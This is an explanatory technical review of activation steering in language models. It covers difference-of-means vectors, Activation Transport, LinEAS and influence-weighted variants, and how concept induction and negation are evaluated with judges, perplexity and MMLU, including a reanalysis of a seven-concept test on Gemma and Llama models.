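# Inducing and negating concepts in language models by intervening on activations, and how to evaluate it

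## The basic operation and what is measured

Activation steering is a technique for changing what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while writing. The model's weights, which were set during training, don't change. Researchers use the technique either to bring a concept into the model's output or to keep one out. A concept here is any nameable topic, object, style or stance that a text can contain or lack, such as "balloon" or "optimistic tone". The technique is appealing because researchers can build an intervention from a few hundred example sentences without retraining the model. It is harder to tell whether the intervention worked, because a concept can become more or less common in the output for reasons that have little to do with control over that concept.

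### Hidden states and places to intervene

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, passes the list through a stack of layers, and converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. Each number the model computes for a token at a layer is an activation, and all the activations for one token at one layer form the hidden state. The models in *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) are of a typical size for this research. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, and Qwen2.5 7B has 28 layers and hidden states of 3,584.

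Two components do the work inside a block. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the current token's numbers on their own. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, write the final hidden state as a plain sum:

final hidden state = E + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + … + (A_L + M_L)

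Here E is the token's initial list of numbers, A and M are the attention and MLP outputs, and L is the number of layers. Because the stream is a sum, a vector added to it after layer 15 stays in the total and can affect every later block as part of its input.

The most common place to intervene is the residual stream, after a block has finished. One can also alter the attention output or the MLP output before it is added to the stream. Some models, including Google's Gemma 2 2B, have a further normalisation layer at that point, which rescales the output to a standard size, and one can intervene just after it. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, found these layers the most suitable site for their method. Llama 3 8B lacks them, so Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, intervened after the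 normalisation layers in a Gemma model and on the MLP output in a Llama model. Any difference between their results for the two models may therefore come from the site as much as from the model.

Interventions also differ in which layers and token positions they change. Dixon and colleagues intervened at every block in their main experiments. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) intervened only at layer 15, and at each step changed only the hidden state of the most recent token.

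### The difference of means

To build the simplest intervention, a researcher collects contrastive examples: one set of texts with the concept and one without. The researcher runs both sets through the model, records the hidden states at a chosen layer and averages each set. The difference between the averages is the steering vector:

v = mean(with concept) − mean(without concept)

While the model generates, the intervention adds a multiple of this vector to the hidden state h:

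h ← h + αv

The number α is the strength. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the average hidden state was (3, 1) for texts with the concept and (1, 1) for texts without it. Then v = (2, 0). A hidden state of (1, 2) becomes (2, 2) at α = 0.5 and (0, 2) at α = −0.5. The second number stays the same because it is equal in the two averages. In a real model, the averages differ at least slightly in nearly all of the several thousand numbers, so adding the vector changes nearly all of them, including many that carry no information about the concept.

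Setting α = 1 would move the average "without" state exactly onto the average "with" state. This gives α a natural unit, but its values aren't directly comparable across papers, because some researchers rescale v first and hidden states grow or shrink with depth. Raj therefore also reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical length of a hidden state at that layer. In the toy case, α = 0.5 adds a vector of length 1 to a state of length 2.24, or about 45% of the state's length. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses the problem that steering too weakly fails to produce the concept, while steering too strongly makes the model's performance collapse.

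The usual explanation for why adding a vector works is the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that a model encodes a high-level concept as a direction in its activation space. One can look for that direction in other ways, such as training a classifier to separate the two sets and using its weights, but *DISCO* (2025) reports in its survey of earlier work that the plain difference of means has proved the most effective choice. Later methods, notably Activation Transport, both rescale and shift each activation, and their strength is written as λ.

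The vector v contains everything that differs on average between the two sets, including differences the researcher didn't intend. If the balloon sentences are shorter than the others, or more often set outdoors, v will carry some of that too. The choice of the "without" set therefore matters. Taimeskhanov and colleagues distinguish two common choices: arbitrary texts that lack the concept, and texts that express its opposite. For "optimistic tone", the second choice means pessimistic texts. Subtracting the resulting vector should then make the model's output more pessimistic, though a researcher who wanted less optimism might have hoped for a neutral tone.

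### Induction and negation

Concept induction means intervening so that the output contains a concept it would otherwise lack, and concept negation, which many papers call suppression or removal, means intervening so that the output lacks a concept it would otherwise contain. The same steering vector can be used for both by flipping the sign of α. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) train a single intervention for both induction and negation.

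Negating a concept here means removing it from what the model writes, which is different from grammatical negation. The sentence "there was no balloon in the sky" is still about a balloon, so an intervention to negate "balloon" that produced it would have failed. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) instead built a steering vector for the word "not". It used 150 sentence pairs in each of four languages, with the sentences in each pair differing only in whether the verb was negated. Adding the vector while a model translated "We will finish the chapter tonight" should produce a sentence saying that we will not, and subtracting it should do the reverse. Unlike concept negation, which should remove content, this intervention succeeded only if the rest of the content survived.

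Telling a model not to mention balloons relies on its handling of the word "not", which varies, while subtracting a balloon vector does not involve the word. On prompts like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a …", Zhou and colleagues found that six open-weight models preferred the correct one of two candidate answers only 45% to 58% of the time, compared with 92% to 97% without the negation.

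Concept negation leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it does not delete knowledge. A model that avoids balloons under an intervention can describe them again once the intervention is off. A low concept score is evidence only about the output under one intervention, at one strength, on one set of prompts.

The choice of prompts matters because it affects the unsteered rate, which is how often the concept appears when the same model writes without the intervention. For seven everyday concepts such as "balloon" and "church", Dixon and colleagues measured an average unsteered score of 0.018 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.035 in Llama 3.2 3B, on a scale from 0 to 1. Induction can therefore raise the score by almost the full scale, but negation on the same prompts would tell us very little, since in Gemma the score could only fall from 0.018 to zero. Testing negation requires prompts that evoke the concept,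 and the measured effect then depends on which prompts are used. In the same study, unsteered Gemma wrote toxic continuations at a rate of 0.107 on one set of provoking prompts and 0.219 on another, so perfect suppression would lower the rate by about 11 percentage points on the first set and 22 on the second.

One remedy is to divide the steered score by the unsteered one, as Fereidouni and colleagues do for concept removal. This makes concepts with different starting rates comparable, but a fall from 2% to 1% then scores the same as a fall from 80% to 40%. Nguyen and colleagues use a stricter rule. They count a case only if the unsteered translation kept the polarity of the source sentence, so that errors the model was already making are not attributed to the vector.

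### Concept presence, text quality and abilities

Most evaluations measure three things, and concept presence gives the headline figure. Because there can be thousands of texts to read, researchers usually give this task to a model judge, a second language model that receives each text and a question. Dixon and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B Instruct a dictionary definition of the concept and asked whether the sentence referred to it, warning that the word itself might not occur. They took the probability the judge assigned to "yes" and pooled it over 500 texts. Other evaluations use the share of texts that a judge marks "yes", or an average rating.

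Text can score high on a concept and still be badly written, so text quality needs to be measured separately. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) had a judge give each answer three scores from 0 to 100, for the target trait, coherence and relevance to the question. Over 50 behaviours, coherence averaged about 49 under steering and about 88 when they asked for the behaviour in the prompt. For personality traits, steering scored slightly higher than prompting on the trait itself (90.8 against 87.9), so the trait score alone would have made steering look like the better method.

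The commonest automatic check is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If a model gave every actual next token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity on that text would be 10; at one in a hundred it would be 100. Papers use the measure in two ways that are easy to confuse, and Rodríguez and colleagues report both:

- The intervened model scores a fixed reference text, in their case 20,000 Wikipedia sentences. The text is constant, so a rise signals a damaged model.
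- A different, unmodified model, in their case Mistral 7B, scores what the intervened model has written. The scorer is constant, so a rise signals stranger text.

Neither measures how good the writing is. A text that repeats one phrase can have a low perplexity because it is easy to predict, and a fluent sentence about a balloon in an unlikely place can have a high one.

Finally, researchers check whether the intervention harms the model's abilities. They run MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, with the intervention switched on and compare the score with the unsteered model's. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Raj adds ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and HellaSwag, which tests commonsense guesses about how a scene continues. Passing these tests gives only limited reassurance, because Raj found that interventions chosen to preserve performance on all three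 could still harm abilities they don't test.

These measurements are most useful together. Dixon and colleagues compared Activation Transport with a variant that gives more weight to some of the examples. In Gemma 2 2B, the variant had the higher concept score, 0.721 against 0.708, but it cut MMLU accuracy from 54.9% to 26.7%, barely above guessing, and raised perplexity on reference text from 32 to about 1,010. The original method also damaged the model, but much less, lowering MMLU accuracy to 46.6% and raising perplexity to 91.

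### Four explanations of a changed score

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) points out that a change in behaviour does not show what caused it. The vector may act through the intended concept, but it may also disrupt the model broadly or carry an artefact of how it was constructed. Four explanations for a change in concept scores need to be told apart, and more than one can be true at once.

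1. The intervention controls the concept. The text stays fluent, the named concept comes or goes, and its neighbours do not move with it. The part of an effect that belongs to the named concept in this way is the intervention's specificity.

2. The intervention damages the text. This is a particular danger for negation, because gibberish rarely mentions balloons. When Dixon and colleagues applied their variant to Llama 3.2 3B in order to induce concepts, perplexity on reference text passed 100,000 and the concept score came out at 0.029, slightly below the unsteered 0.035. In a negation experiment a score that low would have looked like success.

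3. The judge is wrong. It may accept a stray keyword as a reference to the concept, or miss a reference that avoids the word. If it errs equally often on steered and unsteered texts, the comparison between them partly survives. Steered texts are often odd, however, and the judge may well err more on those.

4. The intervention shifts the output towards a whole family of related concepts. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, give the example of a vector built by contrasting an instruction to reason as a Kantian with a neutral instruction. The two instructions differ in which ethical framework they request, but also in requesting one at all, and the vector contains both differences. It could raise the Kantian score just by making the model moralise. Such a change is a generic shift: it would also follow from an intervention not aimed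 at the concept, here one built for a rival framework. The text can be fluent and the judge correct, and the vector can easily outperform random ones, so neither quality checks nor the usual baselines would expose it.

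## Activation Transport: inducing seven everyday concepts

Adding a difference of means shifts every hidden state by the same amount. This puts the average in the right place, but activations may vary more around their average on one set of texts than on the other. Activation Transport corrects for this by scaling each activation as well as shifting it. Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple presented the method at ICLR 2025. They tested it on seven everyday nouns, and Dixon and colleagues repeated that test in 2026 with the same collection of sentences and a second model.

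### Optimal transport in one dimension

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least total effort. A common example is moving a heap of sand into a hole of the same volume. A transport map gives each grain a destination in the hole, and the optimal map minimizes the total effort, where the effort of moving a grain depends on the distance. To induce a concept, the heap (the source) consists of activations computed on texts without the concept, and the hole (the target) consists of activations computed on texts with it. Negating a concept swaps the source and target.

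The problem is hard in thousands of dimensions but easy in one. If the goal is to minimize the total squared distance, the best plan sends the lowest source value to the lowest target value, the next lowest to the next lowest, and so on. For example, with source values 1 and 2 and target values 4 and 6, sending 1 to 4 and 2 to 6 gives a total of 3² + 4² = 25, while sending 1 to 6 and 2 to 4 gives 5² + 2² = 29. The same holds for longer lists, so one can find the best plan by sorting both lists and matching them in order.

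For continuous distributions the rule becomes

T*(a) = Q(F(a))

where F(a) is the fraction of source values at or below a, and Q turns a fraction back into a value of the target. An activation at the 90th percentile of the source goes to the 90th percentile of the target.

### Fitting a line to each activation

A model can have millions of activations, and storing two percentile curves for each would be unwieldy. A few hundred example sentences would also give only a rough idea of the curves. In a summary for general readers, Rodríguez and colleagues name two simplifications that get round this: they treat each activation independently of the others, and they replace its curve with a straight line. The result is Linear-AcT:

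T(a) = ωa + β

To find ω and β for one activation, they sort its n source values and its n target values and fit a line through the sorted pairs by least squares. If a₍ᵢ₎ and b₍ᵢ₎ are the i-th smallest source and target values, and m_a and m_b are the two means, then

ω = Σ (a₍ᵢ₎ − m_a)(b₍ᵢ₎ − m_b) / Σ (a₍ᵢ₎ − m_a)²

β = m_b − ω·m_a

Suppose the source values are 1, 2, 3 and the target values are 4, 6, 8. The means are 2 and 6, so the deviations from the mean are −1, 0, 1 and −2, 0, 2. The products of paired deviations sum to 4 and the squared source deviations sum to 2, so ω = 4 / 2 = 2 and β = 6 − 2 × 2 = 2. The resulting map, 2x + 2, sends 1, 2, 3 to 4, 6, 8. A mean shift would add 4 to each source value and produce 5, 6, 7, which has the same mean as the target but half the spread. Rodríguez and colleagues also test the mean shift, which fixes ω at 1 and sets β = m_b − m_a, under the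 name Mean-AcT.

The 2024 preprint's formula for ω contains a mistake. Rodríguez and colleagues put the target's squared deviations in the denominator, but least squares requires the source's, which the ICLR version uses. In the example, the preprint's formula gives ω = 4/8 = 0.5 and β = 5, so the three values become 5.5, 6 and 6.5, which are further from the target than after a plain mean shift.

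Sorting matters because the sentences in the two sets don't correspond to each other. Without it, the pairs would be arbitrary, and a line fitted to them would have a slope near zero and send every activation to roughly the target mean. Two sorted lists always rise together, so ω can't be negative, and a high activation stays higher than a low one.

The slope ω also equals r × (σ_b/σ_a), where σ_a and σ_b are the standard deviations of source and target and r is the correlation between the sorted lists. If the two distributions have the same shape, r is 1 and the mapped values have the same spread as the target; otherwise r is somewhat lower and the mapped values are too narrowly spread. When both the shapes and the spreads match, ω is 1 and Linear-AcT reduces to Mean-AcT. Rodríguez and colleagues found that the spreads differ between toxic and non-toxic sentences in Gemma 2 2B. They also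 found that most activations have a single-peaked distribution, which makes a line a reasonable substitute for the full curve.

Treating activations independently ignores how they vary together. Suppose two activations are always high together or low together on sentences about football, but vary separately on other sentences. Two separate maps can give each activation the right range, but they can't make the two rise and fall together. The hidden state could then contain a combination that never occurs on real sentences about football, even though each value is normal on its own. Rodríguez and colleagues leave maps that treat activations jointly to future work.

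The strength λ interpolates between the original activation and the mapped one:

T_λ(a) = (1 − λ)a + λT(a)

At λ = 0 nothing changes, and λ = 1 is full transport. At λ = 0.5, the source values 1, 2 and 3 move halfway, to 2.5, 4 and 5.5. Rodríguez and colleagues present this scale as an advantage over steering vectors, whose strength has no natural upper limit. It is an advantage when the vector comes from a classifier, because the length of such a vector has no particular meaning, but it is hard to see an advantage over a difference of means. Putting T(a) = a + β into the formula gives a + λβ, which is an ordinary steering vector at strength λ, and a strength of 1 already meant moving the average all the way. Researchers can also set λ above 1, and Rodríguez and colleagues go up to 10 in their own experiments.

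### From one activation to a whole model

Three further choices turn these lines into an intervention on a model.

Fitting the map requires one value of each activation per sentence, but a sentence has one value per token, so Rodríguez and colleagues take the mean over tokens. When they compared this with other options in a toxicity experiment, using only the last token gave slightly less toxic text (0.47% against 0.70%) but cut MMLU accuracy from 53.1% to 48.5%, whereas the mean kept it at 51.9%. During generation, however, the map acts on the activations of individual tokens. Averages vary less than the values that go into them, so many single-token activations will lie outside the range that the map was fitted on. The close match between distributions that motivates the method is between sentence averages, and it may not hold for individual tokens.

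Each layer's map also changes the input to the layers after it. If the second layer's map were fitted on the unsteered model, it would correct a gap that the first map has already partly closed. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore fit the maps in order. They fit the first layer's map, run the sentences again with that map on, fit the second layer's map to the resulting activations there, and continue to the last layer. As they define the procedure, the sentences with the concept also pass through the earlier maps, so the targets at later layers differ slightly from what an unsteered model would compute on those sentences.

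Fitting the maps in order seems to help only a little. In a toxicity experiment with Gemma 2 2B, 0.56% of continuations were toxic with maps fitted in order and 0.65% with maps fitted all at once, a gap smaller than the variation between runs.

Rodríguez and colleagues transport activations outside the range of the source examples when inducing a concept, but leave them unchanged when removing something, such as toxicity. They argue that a few hundred examples provide little information about extreme values, and that this matters most when the source distribution is narrower than the target, which is typical of removal.

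The example shows why. With source 1, 2, 3 and target 4, 6, 8, the slope is 2, and a stray activation of 10 would become 22. If source and target are swapped, the slope is 0.5 and β is −1, so the same activation would become 4. The slope is below 1 when the source is wider than the target, which pulls outliers in, and above 1 when it is narrower, which pushes them further out. In induction the source covers many topics and the target only one, so slopes below 1 are probably common. Rodríguez and colleagues tested different ranges only on toxicity, where transporting every activation raised perplexity.

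The finished intervention takes up less than a megabyte. It consists of about 120,000 lines, one for each of the 2,304 activations at each of 52 normalisation layers in Gemma 2 2B. If λ is fixed in advance, one can merge the lines into the model's neighbouring linear layers, and generation is then no slower than without the intervention.

### Earlier methods in the same form

Rodríguez and colleagues observe that several older interventions also change each targeted activation a to ωa + β, but choose ω and β by simpler rules.

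The oldest method on their list comes from Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff's *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* (2021). They ranked the 414,720 neurons they considered in GPT-2 Large by how well each one's response predicted that a sentence contained a concept. They then held the best predictors, the "expert" neurons, at their mean value when the concept is present. In the terms above, ω is 0 and β is that mean. They adjusted the strength by changing the number of neurons they held. For the concept "bird", 60 neurons were enough to bring house sparrows into a text that began "Once upon a time", and with 200 the text ended by repeating the word "bird".

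Three methods from 2023 add a vector, so ω is 1. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI), Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model's answers more truthful by changing the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. They trained a classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, then added a vector to the outputs of the heads whose classifiers were most accurate. For the vector's direction, they tried the classifier's weights (the variant that Rodríguez and colleagues label ITI-C) and the difference of means (ITI-M). The difference of means scored 42.3% on their combined measure of truthfulness and informativeness, compared with 34.8% for the classifier's weights and 30.5% for the unsteered model.

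ActAdd, the method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), needs only one pair of prompts. It subtracts the activations on one prompt from those on the other and adds the difference to the model's activations at one layer. With a vector for "weddings" added at the best layer of GPT-2 XL, more than 90% of completions contained a word from a list of wedding words, compared with about 2% without the vector. The gain was 5% to 20% on a range of other topics, which were tested at one fixed strength and scored by a model instead of a word list.

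*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single pair with hundreds. Each pair in this method, CAA, is the same multiple-choice question with two different answer letters. β is the difference in activations at the answer letter, averaged over all pairs. CAA adds β at every token after the user's prompt.

AurA does the reverse, rescaling activations without shifting them. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) measured how well each neuron separates toxic from non-toxic sentences by its AUROC, the chance that it responds more strongly to a random toxic sentence than to a random non-toxic one. They multiplied the activation of every neuron above 0.5 by ω = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5), so an AUROC of 0.75 halves the activation and an AUROC of 1 reduces it to zero.

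| Method | Year | ω | β | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert neurons | 2021 | 0 | mean with the concept | best-predicting neurons |
| ITI | 2023 | 1 | classifier direction or difference of means | selected attention heads |
| ActAdd | 2023 | 1 | difference between two prompts | one layer |
| CAA | 2023 | 1 | difference of means over many pairs | one layer |
| AurA | 2024 | between 0 and 1 | 0 | neurons with AUROC above 0.5 |
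| Mean-AcT | 2024 | 1 | difference of means | all activations at the chosen layers |
| Linear-AcT | 2024 | fitted | fitted | all activations at the chosen layers |

Not all of these methods are transport in a strict sense. Holding a neuron at a constant value maps every source activation to the same point, and AurA shrinks activations towards zero regardless of the non-toxic average. The classifier direction in ITI depends on all the activations of a head together, so ITI doesn't fit each one independently. The common form still helps in interpreting the results. Linear-AcT and Mean-AcT use the same sentences, layers and averaging, so any difference between them in an experiment comes from the fitted slope.

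### The seven-concept test

Rodríguez and colleagues chose seven concepts: football, cloud, baby, church, book, flower and balloon. For each one, they fitted an intervention for Gemma 2 2B using 700 sentences that contain the concept and 700 random sentences collected for other concepts. The sentences come from OneSeC, a collection taken from Wikipedia in which each sentence has one word labelled with its sense in WordNet, a database of English word meanings. Because both sets come from the same source, general features of encyclopaedia prose shouldn't differ much between them.

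At each strength, they generated 500 sentences and asked a judge model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, whether each sentence referred to the concept as WordNet defines it, even if the word itself didn't appear. For "cloud", the definition was "a visible mass of water or ice particles suspended at a considerable altitude". A sentence counted as containing the concept if the judge scored "yes" above "no" as its next word, so a narrow yes counted as much as a confident one. Some of the definitions are fairly broad. "Football" covers any game in which two teams kick or carry a round or oval ball into each other's goal, which includes both soccer and rugby.

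Under Linear-AcT, concept presence peaked at a strength of about 1, with a median of 0.87. At that strength, the generated text had a perplexity of 8.5, measured with Mistral 7B, which Rodríguez and colleagues consider acceptable. At higher strengths, perplexity climbed quickly and the concept appeared less often. Under Mean-AcT, concept presence peaked at a strength of about 2.5. ITI-C reached concept presence and perplexity similar to Linear-AcT's at a strength of about 5.

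The peak near 1 is expected in theory, since full transport is meant to put activations where they would be on text about the concept. The other two peaks are only loosely comparable with it. A strength of 5 for ITI-C means five standard deviations along a classifier's direction, so the larger number doesn't mean ITI-C is a weaker method. ITI-C and Linear-AcT did about equally well at their best strengths, and the advantage of Linear-AcT in this test is that one doesn't have to search for the strength.

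That advantage carried over to other tasks. At λ = 1, Linear-AcT cut the share of continuations that a classifier marked as toxic from 4.2% to 0.6% in Gemma 2 2B and from 5.8% to 1.4% in Llama 3 8B. Mean-AcT achieved nearly the same reductions. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, Linear-AcT raised accuracy from 21.1% to 26.0% in Gemma and from 25.5% to 33.2% in Llama. The best strength for ITI-C ranged from 2 to 8 across these experiments. The same paper applies Activation Transport to image generators, where λ = 1 again gave the best results.

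The late peak of Mean-AcT is harder to explain. At λ = 1 it already moves the average activation to the average for the concept, yet a shift two and a half times as large produces more of the concept. Rodríguez and colleagues take this as a sign that a mean shift approximates the transport map poorly. A more specific possibility is that Linear-AcT induces concepts partly through slopes below 1. With ω = 0.5, an activation keeps only half of its difference from the average, so the preceding text influences it less and the concept influences it relatively more. Mean-AcT does not reduce the influence of the preceding text, so it may need a larger shift to overcome that influence. Rodríguez and colleagues did not test this explanation, but one could test it by comparing the fitted slopes across concepts.

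### The generated texts

The published examples all continue "Once upon a time", and they show changes that the scores don't measure. Without an intervention, Gemma writes about an old man who lives alone in the forest and collects mushrooms. With Linear-AcT for "football" at λ = 0.5, the story is about a woman named Sarah who plays soccer with her friends on Saturday mornings. At λ = 1, the text is no longer a story; it begins "the only way to watch football was on TV" and moves on to the history of the game in England since 1863.

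"Flower" follows the same pattern. At λ = 0.5 the old man is still there and has decided to grow flowers. At λ = 1 the text describes an egg-shaped seed, its first leaves, its sepals, and stalks 5 to 8 mm long. For "cloud", the weaker setting produces a description of the weather on the Isle of Skye, and the stronger one produces a description of an island named the Bermuda, which lies "in middle latitudes of both hemispheres" and has high-level clouds. No island can lie in the middle latitudes of both hemispheres, but neither the concept score nor perplexity penalises this kind of factual error.

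In these examples, the concept appears within the story at λ = 0.5 and replaces the story at λ = 1. Replacement gets a higher concept score because the evaluation doesn't measure whether the text still continues a fairy tale. Someone who wanted a story with a flower in it would probably prefer λ = 0.5.

The full-strength texts also read like encyclopaedia entries, which is odd if both sets of sentences share Wikipedia's style. The fitted slope may again be responsible. Suppose some activation tracks encyclopaedic style, with source values 8, 10, 12 and target values 9, 10, 11. The means are equal, so a mean shift leaves activations unchanged. The least-squares line has ω = 0.5 and β = 5, and it moves a fairy-tale activation of 0 up to 5, halfway to the encyclopaedia. Linear-AcT can therefore bring in features that the two sets share, whereas these cancel in a difference of means. ITI-C, which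 only adds a vector, produced at its best strength a tale about an artist "who lived in the land of flowers". That fits the explanation, but ITI-C's football text drops the story just as Linear-AcT's does, and opens with the same clause about television. A few selected examples aren't enough to show whether the slope is responsible.

ITI-C produces the oddest text, for "cloud" at a strength of 5. It begins with "cloud-based computing infrastructure" and the providers who sell it, followed by a joke that there are now so many providers "in our sky (literally)" that meteorologists can't tell them apart. The first half doesn't fit the WordNet definition of "cloud", so only the joke gives the judge a reason to answer yes.

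The mistake is understandable given the contrastive examples. The sentences without the concept are about things such as churches, babies and books, so a classifier can separate them from sentences about clouds by the word "cloud" as well as by its meaning. None of them uses the word in another sense. Since OneSeC labels word senses, one could add sentences that do. Suau and colleagues had already used the labels in 2021 to build separate interventions for "lead" the metal and "lead" in a race, and published a text for each that showed the right sense.

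### Comparisons the test lacks

Damaged text is unlikely to explain the rise in concept presence. Broken sentences aren't usually about a concept like football, and at a perplexity of 8.5, most of the text was probably readable. The concept test doesn't rule out damage to the model, because it didn't include MMLU. When Dixon and colleagues repeated the test and added that measurement, MMLU accuracy fell by about eight points.

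It is also unlikely that the judge was lenient in general. When the experiment was repeated, a model judge that also worked from WordNet definitions found the seven concepts in only about 2% of unsteered Gemma texts. It may still have been lenient towards steered texts that repeat the keyword or use it in another sense, as the cloud-computing example might. Rodríguez and colleagues also used a trained classifier for toxicity, but they relied on the judge alone for the seven concepts.

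It is unclear whether the interventions are specific to their concepts, because the test has no control that replaces the fitted direction with a random one. Earlier work in the same line did include random controls. Li and colleagues found that a random direction, at its own best strength, raised their truthfulness score by less than one point, compared with nearly twelve for the difference of means. Suau and colleagues compared their 30 expert neurons with ten random sets of 30. In 2024, Suau and colleagues again tested random neurons, and found that damping them raised perplexity and hardly changed toxicity.

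A random direction would probably have induced these seven concepts very rarely, since nouns like "balloon" seldom turn up by chance. It would have been more informative to score the texts from each intervention for the other six concepts. Rodríguez and colleagues had seven interventions and seven definitions, which allow 49 scores at each strength, but they report only the seven where the intervention and definition match. The texts already existed, so the other 42 scores would have required only more questions to the judge. If the intervention for "church" also produced many texts about books, part of its effect would be a generic shift. Even if each intervention had induced only its own concept, this would have been a mild test, because "church" and "football" are easier to tell apart than "football" and "basketball".

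The test also doesn't penalize an intervention for overriding the context, because the model only continues an open-ended phrase, with no question to answer or instruction to follow. It doesn't compare the intervention with prompting either. Starting the story with "Once upon a time there was a balloon" might well have scored higher than 0.87 without any change to the activations.

Finally, the comparison between methods depends on which layers each one acts on. Rodríguez and colleagues used the layers that had worked best for each method against toxicity: attention layers for ITI-C, and the normalisation layers after attention and MLP for both forms of Activation Transport. They therefore didn't tune the layers on the concept test itself, but they assumed that the best layers for reducing toxicity are also the best for inducing a concept such as "balloon". Their truthfulness results suggest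 otherwise, because ITI-C did best there in the MLP layers, and Activation Transport did best on all the normalisation layers, including those before attention and MLP. If the layers had been chosen for induction, ITI-C might have overtaken Linear-AcT or fallen behind it.

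## The seven-concept test repeated with other models, layers and examples

In October 2026, Dixon and colleagues reran the seven-concept test on the same Gemma model and on Llama 3.2 3B. They tested Linear-AcT (AcT from here on) and a successor called LinEAS, and also tried both with a new way of weighting the examples. AcT scored 0.708 on Gemma and 0.251 on Llama, compared with 0.87 in the original test.

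### LinEAS: fitting all the maps together

AcT fits each layer's map without accounting for its effect on later layers. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces LinEAS, which fits all the maps jointly. LinEAS still changes each activation a to ωa + β, and differs from AcT only in how it finds ω and β.

Sentences without the concept go through the model with all the maps switched on, and sentences with the concept go through the untouched model. For each activation, the method sorts the two lists of values, matches them in order and averages the squared differences. Adding this up over all activations and layers gives the loss:

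loss = Σ (over layers and activations) (1/n) Σᵢ (u₍ᵢ₎ − v₍ᵢ₎)²

Here u₍ᵢ₎ and v₍ᵢ₎ are the i-th smallest steered and target values. Gradient descent then adjusts every ω and β over 1,000 small steps to lower the loss. If a map at layer 5 improves the match there but worsens it at later layers, the loss goes up, so the procedure may end with a poorer match at layer 5. Joint fitting is slower. With 32 sentences in each set, LinEAS took 564 seconds and AcT took 16.

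One can also add a penalty for every activation whose map isn't the identity (ω = 1 and β = 0). With this penalty, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues changed only about 1% of the activations in Qwen 7B and reduced toxicity about as much as when they changed all of them.

In the LinEAS paper's test of single concepts on Gemma 2 2B (day, night, elephant, football and fishing), the concept appeared in 73% of texts under LinEAS and 82% under AcT. When the maps for two concepts were applied one after the other, both concepts appeared in 19% of texts under LinEAS and 1.3% under AcT. Asking for both concepts in the prompt produced both in 17% of texts.

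### Weighting examples by influence

Both methods give every example equal weight, so a sentence that mentions a church in passing counts as much as one about a church. Dixon and colleagues give more weight to the sentences that would most increase the model's preference for the concept if the model were trained on them.

To measure that preference, they had Claude Sonnet 5 write sets of three short texts: an opening, a completion with the concept, and a completion without it. Their example is the opening "she looked out the window and saw an elegant tall", followed by either "striding giraffe" or "soaring cloud". The preference φ compares the log-probabilities of the two completions, each divided by its number of tokens (T₊ and T₋):

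φ = (1/T₊) log p(with concept | opening) − (1/T₋) log p(without concept | opening)

The gradient of φ is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights would raise the preference fastest. They scale each gradient to length 1 and average them over all the sets to get a single direction q. The influence of an example sentence z is then

influence(z) = −q · (G + δI)⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the gradient of the model's prediction error on z, so −∇L(z) is the direction in which training on z would move the weights. The matrix G measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the model's predictions on 100 extracts from Wikipedia. Its inverse scales down directions that change these predictions a lot, and the constant δ keeps the inverse stable. A sentence therefore scores high if training on it would raise the preference for the concept while changing little else, though the model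 is never trained on the sentences.

The calculation covers only the MLP weights and treats each weight matrix separately, so every sentence gets a score at each layer. Dixon and colleagues convert each layer's scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, and use these to weight the sentences when fitting that layer's map.

In the earlier example, source values 1, 2, 3 and target values 4, 6, 8 gave the map 2x + 2. If the three target sentences instead have weights 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, the lowest third of the target contains both 4 and 6. The source value 1, which is the lowest third of the source, is then paired with their average, 5, and the source values 2 and 3 are both paired with 8. The least-squares line becomes 1.5x + 4, which sends 1, 2, 3 to 5.5, 7, 8.5. The target mean moves from 6 to 7, towards 8, the value with the largest weight.

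The weighted methods are called IF-Act and IF-LinEAS. Dixon and colleagues designed the weighting for broad themes such as toxicity. They expected it to suit these seven concepts less well, because a concept like "balloon" depends largely on particular words.

### Concept scores and damage to the model

The table shows averages over the seven concepts at full strength (λ = 1).

| Model | Method | Concept score | Perplexity of generated text | Perplexity on WikiText | MMLU |
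|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | unsteered | 0.018 | 6.6 | 32 | 54.9% |
| | AcT | 0.708 | 11.2 | 91 | 46.6% |
| | IF-Act | 0.721 | 32.3 | 1,010 | 26.7% |
| | LinEAS | 0.544 | 8.4 | 55 | 49.9% |
| | IF-LinEAS | 0.584 | 8.5 | 62 | 48.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | unsteered | 0.035 | 5.0 | 24 | 55.7% |
| | AcT | 0.251 | 6.4 | 39 | 43.1% |
| | IF-Act | 0.029 | 110.8 | 185,000 | 28.9% |
| | LinEAS | 0.287 | 5.7 | 45 | 49.7% |
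| | IF-LinEAS | 0.420 | 8.5 | 150 | 41.0% |

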